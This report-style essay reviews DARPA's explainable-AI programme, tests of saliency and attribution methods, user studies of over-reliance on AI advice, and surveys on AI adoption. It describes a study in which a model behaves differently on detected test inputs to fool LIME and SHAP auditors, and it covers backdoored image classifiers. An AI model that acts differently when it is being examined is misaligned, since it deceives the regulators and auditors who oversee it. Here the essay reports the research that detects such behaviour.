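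DARPA's budget document *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) explicitly links XAI to adoption. It states that systems had to explain themselves for developers, users and senior leaders to "feel confident enough to deploy and use AI ...". XAI's budget was $17.4 million in fiscal 2018 and $18.8 million in fiscal 2019, and DARPA requested $26.1 million for fiscal 2020. If its 12 research teams had shared the 2019 money equally, each would have had about $1.6 million. This is close to the first-cycle cap on an AI Forge project, but DARPA planned XAI as a four-year effort.

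DARPA told bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that the intended user was an expert in the subject but not in AI, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), Gunning, who created the programme and ran it until 2019, listed the questions such a user would ask, from "Why did you do that?" to "How do I correct an error?"

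Eleven teams built systems that combined a model with an interface for explaining it. DARPA suggested modifying a deep network so that it learned features that were easier to explain, using a more readable kind of model, or treating a model as a black box and inferring a simpler approximation from its behaviour. The twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

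The original evaluation plan was good because it could have shown which methods helped people most. The teams would test their systems on problems of their own choosing for 18 months, then work on common problems for 30 months while the evaluator measured each model's accuracy and how much its explanations helped people with a task. The evaluator would also test existing techniques with a basic interface, as a baseline. The milestones required teams to demonstrate their systems, take part in evaluations and deliver software, but none concerned use outside the programme.

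### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. Turek, who had taken over from Gunning as programme manager, summarised the results in a July 2021 presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for the help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. This is encouraging because appropriate reliance depends on noticing when the AI is wrong.

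Researchers from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare studied radiologists who used an algorithm to detect collapsed lungs. Their system explained each decision by showing similar images, chosen to teach a person how the algorithm decides. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether a lung had collapsed. A doctor who can predict a system's answers can more easily notice its mistakes, but the finding does not show that the radiologists diagnosed more patients correctly.

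About 85 per cent of the participants worked unsupervised on services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people small sums for online tasks. Most were probably unlike the analysts DARPA had in mind. Turek also gives no effect sizes for his general findings, so it is hard to tell how much explanations helped.

The comparison on common problems did not go ahead as planned. In 2021, the programme's managers and evaluator explained that they had come to see more value in trying many approaches on many kinds of problem. The evaluator instead developed a system for scoring the design of each team's user studies. This may well have improved the studies, but good studies of different tasks cannot show which method of explanation is best, because a robot's account of its route and a heat map on a photograph of a bird, for example, have too little in common to compare.

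The psychology team was supposed to deliver a computational model that could predict which explanations would work, but this proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead. The managers concluded that different users need different explanations and that measuring the quality of an explanation needed much more work. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a literature review, reports that researchers still have no common definition of a good explanation and mostly rely on their own intuition.

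### Explanations that failed their tests

While DARPA was funding XAI, other researchers found serious faults in some popular explanation methods. One of the most common ways to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. If the map for a pneumonia detector highlights a cloudy patch in the left lung, a doctor will probably be reassured.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and redrew the map after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map of its reasoning should change a great deal. Some methods passed, including the simplest one, which measures how sensitive the answer is to each pixel. But maps from guided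 backpropagation barely changed when the higher layers were randomised. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, and again some of the maps looked much like those from a network trained on the correct labels.

The likely reason is that some methods behave partly like edge detectors. They would outline the cloudy patch whether or not the network had learned to detect pneumonia. A doctor could not tell this from the map, because a good explanation would also outline the patch.

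Other explanations can be deliberately manipulated. LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, explain a decision by altering the input many times and observing how the output changes. Many of the altered records describe implausible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) trained a detector to recognise such records and built it into a model that used a sensitive attribute, such as race, to make decisions about real people but switched to a harmless feature for altered records. LIME and SHAP often ranked the harmless feature as the most important, although SHAP was harder to fool.

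A dishonest lender could deceive a regulator in the same way if the regulator tests a model by changing one number in an application and the changed copies look artificial enough to detect. A regulator who could examine the model itself would have a better chance of finding the detector. This is a good argument for interpretability over explanations drawn from behaviour alone.

### Rudin's case for readable models

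Cynthia Rudin (2019) objected to the whole approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it, so an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. If the explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, someone who has been refused bail cannot tell whether her case is among the other 10 per cent.

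Rudin also argued that when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, a readable model can usually be as accurate as an opaque one. DARPA had designed XAI around an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, and Rudin criticised the chart it used to illustrate this. One of her examples of a readable model uses a few short rules about age, sex and past offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some American courts use. The readable pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built also supports her view.

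Some of XAI's own results also weakened DARPA's starting assumption of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, used an explanation technique to check whether a network had looked at the right part of an image, and to correct its answer if it had not. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 on aircraft. These gains are small, but a strict trade-off would have produced losses. By 2021 Turek was labelling the trade-off chart "notional".

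### What survives the criticism

Rudin's alternative is weakest for images and text, because it is much harder to build an interpretable model that matches a large network on them. People who work with such data may have to choose between an imperfect explanation and no explanation.

An imperfect explanation can also be useful if the user has a way to check it. XAI researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked on poisoned classifiers, which someone has secretly trained to make mistakes whenever a trigger, such as a coloured patch, appears in an image. Their tool generated altered images that hinted at possible triggers, which the user then tested on the classifier. As of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than automated detectors alone.

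Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) in turn criticized Adebayo's test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They pointed out that a network with random upper layers still passes on much of the structure of the original image, so a map can keep its general shape for legitimate reasons. They also noted that a map of pure noise would do well on the test. Passing the test therefore does not show that a method is good, although failing it is still a reason for suspicion.

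*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that, for sufficiently complex models, a family of attribution methods that includes SHAP can fail to do better than random guessing at some basic questions, such as whether raising an input would raise the output. These methods do not necessarily fail on every model, but a user needs separate evidence that the method works for her question. Often the simplest way to get that evidence is to change the input and run the model again.

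XAI's second-level success was therefore mixed. Researchers had better techniques in 2021 than in 2016 and understood much better how explanations go wrong, but they did not have a general method that an official could trust without further checks.

### From research to service

The best-documented XAI product to reach the military is software for testing models. DARPA planned to make its toolkits available for "transition into defense or commercial applications", according to a copy of its programme text on StratML (2020). Kitware, a software company that took part in XAI, built the first version of the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) in a one-year follow-on, which it attributes to the programme's success.

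The toolkit is now part of JATIC, a Pentagon project that develops shared software for testing AI models. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) describes XAITK as a platform for saliency methods, focused on computer vision. In November 2024, Kitware won a one-year, $2.2 million contract to continue work on XAITK and a second toolkit, which tests whether image models still work when conditions change.

This is a real transition from research into government software, and the Pentagon has renewed its funding. But Kitware still described use in more operational settings and wider adoption across the department as future goals. There seems to be no public record of a military system in service whose operators rely on explanations developed under XAI, or of a deployment decision that depended on the toolkit.

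There is little more to report outside the military. GE Healthcare worked with Rutgers on the collapsed-lung research, but there is no clear public record of a resulting product. *3rd Annual NOAA Workshop on Leveraging AI* reports that Kitware also applied explainable image classification to fish and penguins, using software developed for the US oceans agency. This application is sensible but not high-stakes.

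None of this proves that XAI failed, because some uses may be classified, companies may have borrowed ideas without crediting DARPA, and early research often takes more than five years to reach a product.

### The missing comparison

Even a list of ten systems in service would not show that XAI had increased adoption, because their owners might have adopted them anyway. As a hypothetical test, the Pentagon could have given the same image classifier to 20 intelligence units, added explanations for ten chosen at random, and counted how many units in each group still used it after a year. XAI's user studies could measure how explanations affected a person's performance on a task, but not what an organisation did over several years.

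Without a comparison group, a change in adoption could have too many causes other than explainable AI funding. AI models improved greatly during these years. DARPA was also running Assured Autonomy, a programme of similar size that relied on formal proofs, simulation and monitoring rather than explanations. Its stated purpose was to help the Defense Department "more rapidly and efficiently deploy" systems that learn.

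NSF made a similar promise about civilian AI. In a joint programme with Amazon on fairness, NSF (2019) argued that broad acceptance of AI depends on trustworthiness, which depends on showing that systems are fair, transparent, explainable and accountable. It expected to spend $7.6 million on six to nine projects that would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". NSF (2021) repeated the promise in a later call. If AI use then grew, DARPA and NSF could each claim some of the credit, but nobody could check whether their funding had contributed to the growth.

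XAI was also a small part of the Pentagon's AI spending. Federal Budget IQ (2019) cites an official estimate of nearly $1 billion for the department's AI investments, and XAI's fiscal 2019 budget would be about 2 per cent of that. Defence agencies did not release detailed AI budgets, so outside researchers could not easily have compared parts of the military that received explanation tools with those that did not.

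The lack of a comparison also makes it hard for critics to show that XAI failed. Even if military adoption was slow after 2021, it might have been slower without the programme. A future funder could cheaply avoid this problem by releasing a new tool to half of the interested offices a year before the rest. Open licences make this harder because anybody can download the tool, but the funder could still stagger training and technical support.

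### Lessons for language models

Little of XAI's software can be used directly on large language models, since XAITK is mainly for images. Kitware is building a separate toolkit for generative AI, according to its *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* page. Rudin's proposal is also hard to apply, because nobody has built a readable model that can write and reason like a large language model. A lender can still follow part of her advice by using a readable formula to make the final decision.

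The tests are more useful. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of randomised weights to a newer method. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automated procedure scored how easily the resulting features could be described, and the scores were similar to those for trained models. A list of features with sensible names is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found what a model learned, for much the same reason that a plausible heat map is. The researcher still has to test the features by ablation or steering.

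XAI's findings about people may matter even more for language models. Its participants liked receiving explanations, and a language model can produce as many as users want. Some participants also struggled with explanations that took effort to interpret, and the record of an AI agent's 300 steps is far harder to interpret than one heat map. Later experiments examine how people respond to such explanations, but funders still face the problem of choosing participants. To learn whether an explanation helps a logistics officer, a research team needs logistics officers, a realistic task and enough time to see whether they keep using the system. XAI relied mostly on unsupervised participants even though it had four years, and an AI Forge team has 12 months.

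## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions and use

In most experiments on explanations, a person sees an AI system's recommendation, with or without an explanation, and makes the final decision. Researchers then measure how much she trusts the system, how often she follows its recommendations and how often her decisions are right. In several of the most careful experiments, these three measures did not rise together, although the adoption rationale assumes that they do.

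### A hundred cases

In a hypothetical example, a triage nurse answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 patients, with advice from an AI system that is right about 80 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting the advice replaces a right answer with a wrong one, or vice versa.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
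| Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Total followed | 80 | 92 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Correct answers | 72 + 12 = 84 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

With explanations, the nurse follows 12 more recommendations but gets four fewer patients right, and her score of 80 is no better than the system's own. Her score falls because of over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong. She accepts 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations, up from 8 without explanations. A hospital that tracked only how often she followed the system would see an improvement.

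If a user follows 4 more pieces of right advice and 8 more pieces of wrong advice, her use of the advice rises by 12 (4 + 8), but her correct answers fall by 4 (4 − 8 = −4). Measuring use alone therefore cannot show whether her decisions got better.

The same change in behaviour could be harmless with a more accurate system. The nurse went from following 90 per cent of right advice to 95 per cent, and from 40 per cent of wrong advice to 80 per cent. If the system were right about 95 of 100 patients, that shift would raise her average score from 88.5 to 91.25, because she would receive so little wrong advice. She would still do worse than the system alone and would catch only one of its five errors.

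Some studies leave out wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In the nurse's case, that would mean looking only at the first row of the table and concluding that explanations raise accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent. The researchers acknowledge the problem and recommend that later studies include AI errors.

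### More agreement, no more accuracy

In early studies, people who saw AI recommendations with explanations did better than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 51 per cent accuracy, the AI achieved 87 per cent, and the two together achieved 75 per cent. Explanations might have helped in such studies simply by persuading people to defer to the AI.

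Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Online workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the recommendation. For logic questions, it was a short argument written by an expert.

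On the beer reviews, people alone were 82 per cent accurate and the AI alone was 84 per cent accurate. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation reached 88 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. AI help also improved accuracy on the other tasks, but showing explanations as well as a confidence score did not improve it significantly further.

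Explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice, whether or not it was right. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes on them without help.

Participants also liked some explanations that did not help them. On the beer reviews, 57 per cent found the AI useful when they saw just its confidence score, compared with 70 per cent when they also saw explanations prepared by an expert, which included the opposing case when the AI was unsure. A company that relied on customer feedback would probably add the explanations, and might well sell more of its product.

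### A readable model and a strange apartment

Highlighted words may be poor explanations, and people might do better if they could see the whole model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online workers and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula's predictions, and only some could see the formula itself. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but both versions gave the same predictions for the apartments used to compare the groups.

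People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing its predictions. They did not follow those predictions on ordinary apartments any more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact formula followed theirs, although following either formula would have made them more accurate.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who could not. Converting the reported test statistics gives a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in that experiment and between 0.3 and 0.4 in two of the others. These effects are small to moderate and in the opposite direction from what advocates of transparency would expect.

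This is probably because people who were busy with the formula overlooked the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it largely disappeared when participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. A designer could use either remedy without making the model easier to understand.

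In the pneumonia project, a readable model let researchers who were examining it for faults find and correct the asthma error. The participants here were instead pricing one apartment after another, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

### Clinicians and biased advice

Results from online workers pricing apartments may not apply to hospitals. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised experiment with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each clinician read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

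Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a standard AI model and from one the researchers had deliberately biased. With the standard model and its explanations, diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the clinicians' baseline, though part of that gain came from the predictions themselves. With the biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and the researchers found that explanations did not make up for the harm.

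The explanations were image-based, and for the biased model they revealed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw that the model was using bone density to diagnose a lung disease had good reason to ignore it, but the explanations did not restore the lost accuracy. An accurate explanation can therefore still fail to protect the patient, because the person reading it must also recognise what is wrong and act on it.

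Explanations can also add little when the AI is helpful. In an experiment described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with AI predictions, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the predictions and to 88.5 per cent with the heat maps. The second increase was not statistically significant and amounts to one extra correct scan for every five surgeons. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16 per cent, as having a low risk of bias, so much of the more favourable evidence in medical imaging is weak.

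### When checking is easier than doing

Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make the AI's answer much easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading the explanation takes as long as solving the problem, many will just accept the advice.

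A set of five studies used mazes to test whether explanations make people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Half of them also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In the first study, which had 340 participants, the drawn route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers on the small and medium mazes. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. The researchers had expected a benefit on the medium mazes too, so the task had to be harder than they had thought before the explanation helped.

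Further studies supported the same account. People relied less on wrong advice when they earned more for correct answers and when the explanation was easier to use, such as a drawn route instead of a written list of turns.

Anyone can see that a route drawn through a wall is wrong, but mistakes in most explanations of real AI systems are harder to spot. A heat map over a lung shows which areas affected the model's output, but the doctor still has to diagnose the patient. The researchers also generated the routes themselves and made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A language model could give a wrong answer with an explanation that has no obvious flaw.

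The result suggests building software that gives advice a doctor can check in a minute, such as a drug warning that links to the prescriptions and the known interaction. The exemption in American device law already favours such software.

A designer can also make people think before they accept advice, for instance by making them wait for the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance, but people also followed correct advice less often. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Buyers who choose the product that users prefer may therefore get the one that leads to worse decisions.

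### The combined evidence

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on this scale. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74 per cent of people without it. But people with AI did worse, by 0.23, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether an experiment included explanations made no significant difference to either result, and the researchers suggested that the field focus less on explanations.

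Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. The combination beat both by an average of 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. One research team had used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate each time. People identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore advice. If so, a hospital might gain more from training its staff than from explaining its model.

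### Language models change part of the picture

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the work of finding papers and extracting figures. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The overall pattern was similar. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone.

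The finding on explanations did change, as experiments in which the AI gave an explanation now showed significantly larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002). This is the best recent evidence in favour of explanations, and anyone who cites the 2024 result should mention it.

It falls well short of proof, though. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory because it compares different experiments, and the ones with explanations may also have had better models or different tasks. They tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. The AI agents may also have made errors. A second AI system agreed with 83 per cent of their decisions about which papers to include after full review, and most of the human checks covered only 30 papers at each stage.

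The measured benefit of an explanation also depends on the baseline. If a model is much better than the person using it, an explanation that only makes her follow the model more often will increase her gain over working alone, as it did for the nurse with the 95 per cent accurate system. Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar link between explanations and whether the person and the AI together outperform the better of the two alone.

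A smaller experiment suggests that explanations could make people follow AI advice more, even when it is wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that explains an AI system's advice in conversation. Participants who trusted the system more were better at accepting right advice but worse at rejecting wrong advice. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so trust had no significant correlation with accuracy. The researchers think the explanations increased over-reliance partly by making people trust the system more and feel they understood it better. These are correlations, so they do not establish the cause, but they fit what Bansal and colleagues found with highlighted words.

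The update also found that online workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. Many of the older studies relied on online workers, so those studies may understate how much AI can help professionals. This finding doesn't show whether professionals also gain more from explanations, and the results from neurosurgeons and hospital clinicians are not very encouraging.

### From one user to an institution

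These experiments can show whether explanations change trust, reliance or accuracy, at least for the people and tasks tested. They cannot show whether a hospital would buy a system or a regulator would approve it, because participants are given the system. A hospital must decide whether to pay for the software, connect it to patient records and accept liability for its mistakes. It might buy the version with explanations because nurses like it, or reject that version after a trial because nurses made more errors with it.

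The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) notes that explanations may increase trust in some settings but not in all. Even where they increase trust, they may not increase adoption, because a purchasing committee may never see them or may care more about price.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues state that they did not study adoption, and no participant had to choose whether to adopt a model. They suggest that people might be more willing to adopt simple models because they find them appealing. Since the readable two-fact formula helped people about as much as the others on ordinary apartments, greater adoption could improve decisions overall. This is probably the most favourable reading of their results for the adoption rationale, because it requires explanations only to get a useful system adopted, not to improve anyone's judgement.

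### Engineers and auditors

The adoption rationale depends at least as much on explanations for engineers and auditors, who look for faults before anyone uses a system. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* points out that engineers typically want to understand a model's inner workings, for example to debug it, while clinicians care more about the clinical relevance of its output. The clinicians in the Jabbour experiment saw a few images each, but an engineer can examine thousands of cases at once, and one who saw the model highlight bones in patient after patient would have a much better chance of recognising the bias.

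Researchers have found real faults this way. One group built a model to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital, using many variables from patient records. On closer inspection, a visit from a priest turned out to be a strong predictor of death. The pattern makes sense, but the model could misjudge patients if visiting habits changed, or at a hospital with different customs. Other researchers used heat maps and image-generating networks to look for misleading cues in models that detected COVID-19 on chest scans.

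For their experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed apartments that the model would misprice. They found them by reading the model's formula and noticing the large weight on bathrooms, and they observe that this would have been harder with an opaque model. Showing participants the same formula, however, made them worse at correcting the error.

Such cases show that inspection can find faults, but not how often it does, or whether ordinary testing would have found them sooner. A controlled study would plant faults in a model, give some engineers tools for reading its internals and others only its outputs, then count the faults each group found and the false alarms it raised. The closest results so far are mixed. An explanation tool helped people spot poisoned image classifiers, but reading activations did not help AI agents predict a language model's behaviour.

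Poor results for users therefore do not refute the case for funding interpretability, since most of those studies did not test this use. But persuasive explanations may mislead engineers too. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them. An engineer who accepts a bad explanation can affect more patients than a nurse who accepts one about a single patient, because the engineer may release the faulty model to every hospital that uses it.

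## Surveys of adoption barriers and records of actual deployment

In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, 79 per cent called transparency and explainability a constraint on their use of AI, and 75 per cent were already using it. Some firms evidently use AI even though they find its opacity troublesome. The best evidence of how often that happens comes from comparing the barriers organisations name with what they then deploy.

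### What organisations name as barriers

The figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It drew responses from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks. Each firm rated possible constraints as large, medium or small. The table gives the percentage of firms that chose each rating, and the last column gives the total.

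| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of talent and skills | 25 | 32 | 24 | 81 |
| Safety, security and robustness | 19 | 32 | 30 | 81 |
| Transparency and explainability | 16 | 38 | 25 | 79 |
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23 | 29 | 10 | 62 |
| Resilience and cybersecurity rules | 12 | 22 | 17 | 51 |
| The FCA's Consumer Duty and conduct rules | 5 | 21 | 23 | 49 |

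Explainability was a common constraint but seldom a firm's largest. It ranks fourth when only large constraints are counted, behind skills, data protection and safety. When medium constraints are included, it ranks second at 54 per cent, behind skills at 57. With 118 firms, each firm accounts for almost a percentage point, so the small gaps mean little.

The two regulators repeated the survey in 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86 per cent of 196 respondents used AI, though the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed. The detailed results come from 105 firms. Limited transparency was again a prominent constraint, alongside information security and operational resilience.

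Contracts can secure some of that transparency. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) lists transparency about training data, model behaviour and limitations among the terms firms now negotiate in AI contracts. A supplier can already disclose its training data and known weaknesses, so interpretability research helps only with what the supplier itself does not know.

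Outside finance, the main reason businesses don't adopt AI is that they see no need for it. The US Census Bureau asked businesses that did not expect to use AI in the following six months why they didn't. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that the most common answer in the state was that AI was not applicable to the business, followed by a lack of knowledge about what AI can do. North Carolina's figures for AI use are within about a percentage point of the national ones, so its reasons are probably typical too. Businesses that see no use for AI are not holding back for lack of better interpretability tools.

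This is the largest of the surveys, with about 117,000 responses nationally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only around 10 per cent of the businesses the Bureau approached replied. The survey also counts a bakery and a hospital chain as one business each. Weighting firms by employment raised the share using AI from 18 to 32 per cent. The adoption rationale concerns a few large organisations in risky fields, whose reasons could differ from the average without changing the published ranking.

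The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, asked 12 selected federal agencies with generative AI projects about their difficulties. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the difficulty of complying with federal policy while the technology keeps changing. ExecutiveGov also lists data privacy rules, technical resources and funding, and keeping acceptable-use policies up to date. Despite these difficulties, the agencies' generative AI projects rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to MeriTalk.

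Individual employees have other reasons for not using AI. *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which nearly half of the workers who did not use AI had ethical objections or worried about privacy and security. Others felt unprepared or feared that AI would replace them. Explaining a model's internals accurately would do little to persuade someone who thinks using the model at all is wrong.

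### Naming a risk and refusing a system

Suppose the head of lending at a bank answers a survey and marks "explainability" as a medium constraint on a new credit model. She might pay for extra testing and then use the model, use it only to sort applications for a human reviewer, or reject it. Her survey answer would be the same in all three cases, but only the third is a refusal to adopt, and in the first the constraint adds expense without reducing adoption.

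Surveys that separate risks from barriers suggest that many organisations are in the first two positions. In a 2024 McKinsey survey of more than 1,300 people, 40 per cent named explainability as a key risk of adopting generative AI, but only 17 per cent said their organisations were working to reduce it. The law firm Burges Salmon summarised a global survey of financial services in 2026. Lack of explainability was among the top-ranked risks, while the persistent obstacles to adoption were poor data, old computer systems and a shortage of skilled people.

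Researchers for FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft asked 300 banking leaders in 31 countries about the choice more directly, and 63 per cent said they would be willing to use a black-box model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) also reports that 299 of the 300 banks already used AI of some kind in credit and risk decisions. SAS and Microsoft both sell AI products, and an alarming result helps to sell software for governing them. Stated willingness to use a model is also only an opinion, as is a complaint about opacity. Still, unlike most barrier surveys, this one made respondents weigh explainability against other benefits, and most were willing to give it up.

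Firms can also be wrong about their own reasons. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared what businesses told the Census Bureau with what happened later. TechInformed reports that by late 2025 businesses could forecast their use of AI well. Just over 20 per cent expected to use it within six months, and just over 21 per cent then did. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match later results in their industries. Those were reasons for adopting AI, not for holding back, but managers' explanations for waiting deserve at least as much caution.

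The best evidence that opacity delays deployment comes from three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. The Bank of England (2026) reports that firms' risk departments, which check other departments' models, were cautious about AI in ways that may slow deployment. This was partly because of a shortage of expertise and partly because they wanted to demonstrate full compliance, which is hard when the usual validation method involves understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs.

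This resembles the obstacle that the adoption rationale describes, but the participants did not ask for interpretability research. Instead, they proposed changing what counts as evidence. They said that the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings was no longer tenable or fully effective for complex models, and several wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and guardrails.

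The banks may have given up on understanding their models because nobody could sell them a way to do it, and it may be that they would adopt one that worked. But their regulator seems content with the change. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA accepts that firms may not be able to explain complex systems in technical detail, and it criticises firms that concentrate on explaining how a model works when they should be demonstrating good outcomes.

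In the 2024 survey, 81 per cent of firms using AI already applied some explainability method. The most popular were feature importance and Shapley values, the basis of the attribution method SHAP. Researchers have documented SHAP's weaknesses extensively. Only 34 per cent of firms claimed a complete understanding of the AI they used or planned to use, while 46 per cent claimed a partial one. A better method would therefore compete with a flawed one that many firms seem to find good enough.

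### How high the stakes are

A rise in AI use is weak evidence for or against the adoption rationale if most of the new use is trivial, because nobody needs to understand a language model's internals to have it draft an advertisement. American businesses that use AI do so mainly in sales and marketing, strategy and IT, and their workers' most common task for generative AI is writing or editing. According to the abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 per cent of adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions.

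British financial firms rated the stakes themselves. In 2024 they classed 62 per cent of their AI uses as low in materiality, which means the potential effect on the business and its customers, and 16 per cent as high. For foundation models, the large general-purpose kind that includes language models, only 12 per cent were high. Foundation models made up 17 per cent of all uses, so the figure for everything else works out as

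(16 − 0.17 × 12) ÷ 0.83 ≈ 17 per cent.

Firms were thus somewhat less likely to use the most opaque models for important work. The 5-point gap is in the direction the adoption rationale predicts, but one would expect the same of any technology that had been on sale for only a couple of years.

The 2026 survey suggests the opposite. Outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of all AI systems but 53 per cent of those that firms rated highly material, so a bought system was about 1.8 times as likely to be highly material as one built in-house. If poor understanding kept AI away from important work, bought systems should be rarer there, because firms had said in 2024 that they understood bought models less well than their own. The comparison is rough, since ten large firms accounted for 62 per cent of the highly material systems and a bought system may be quite simple. For highly material systems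 from suppliers, 81 per cent of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract.

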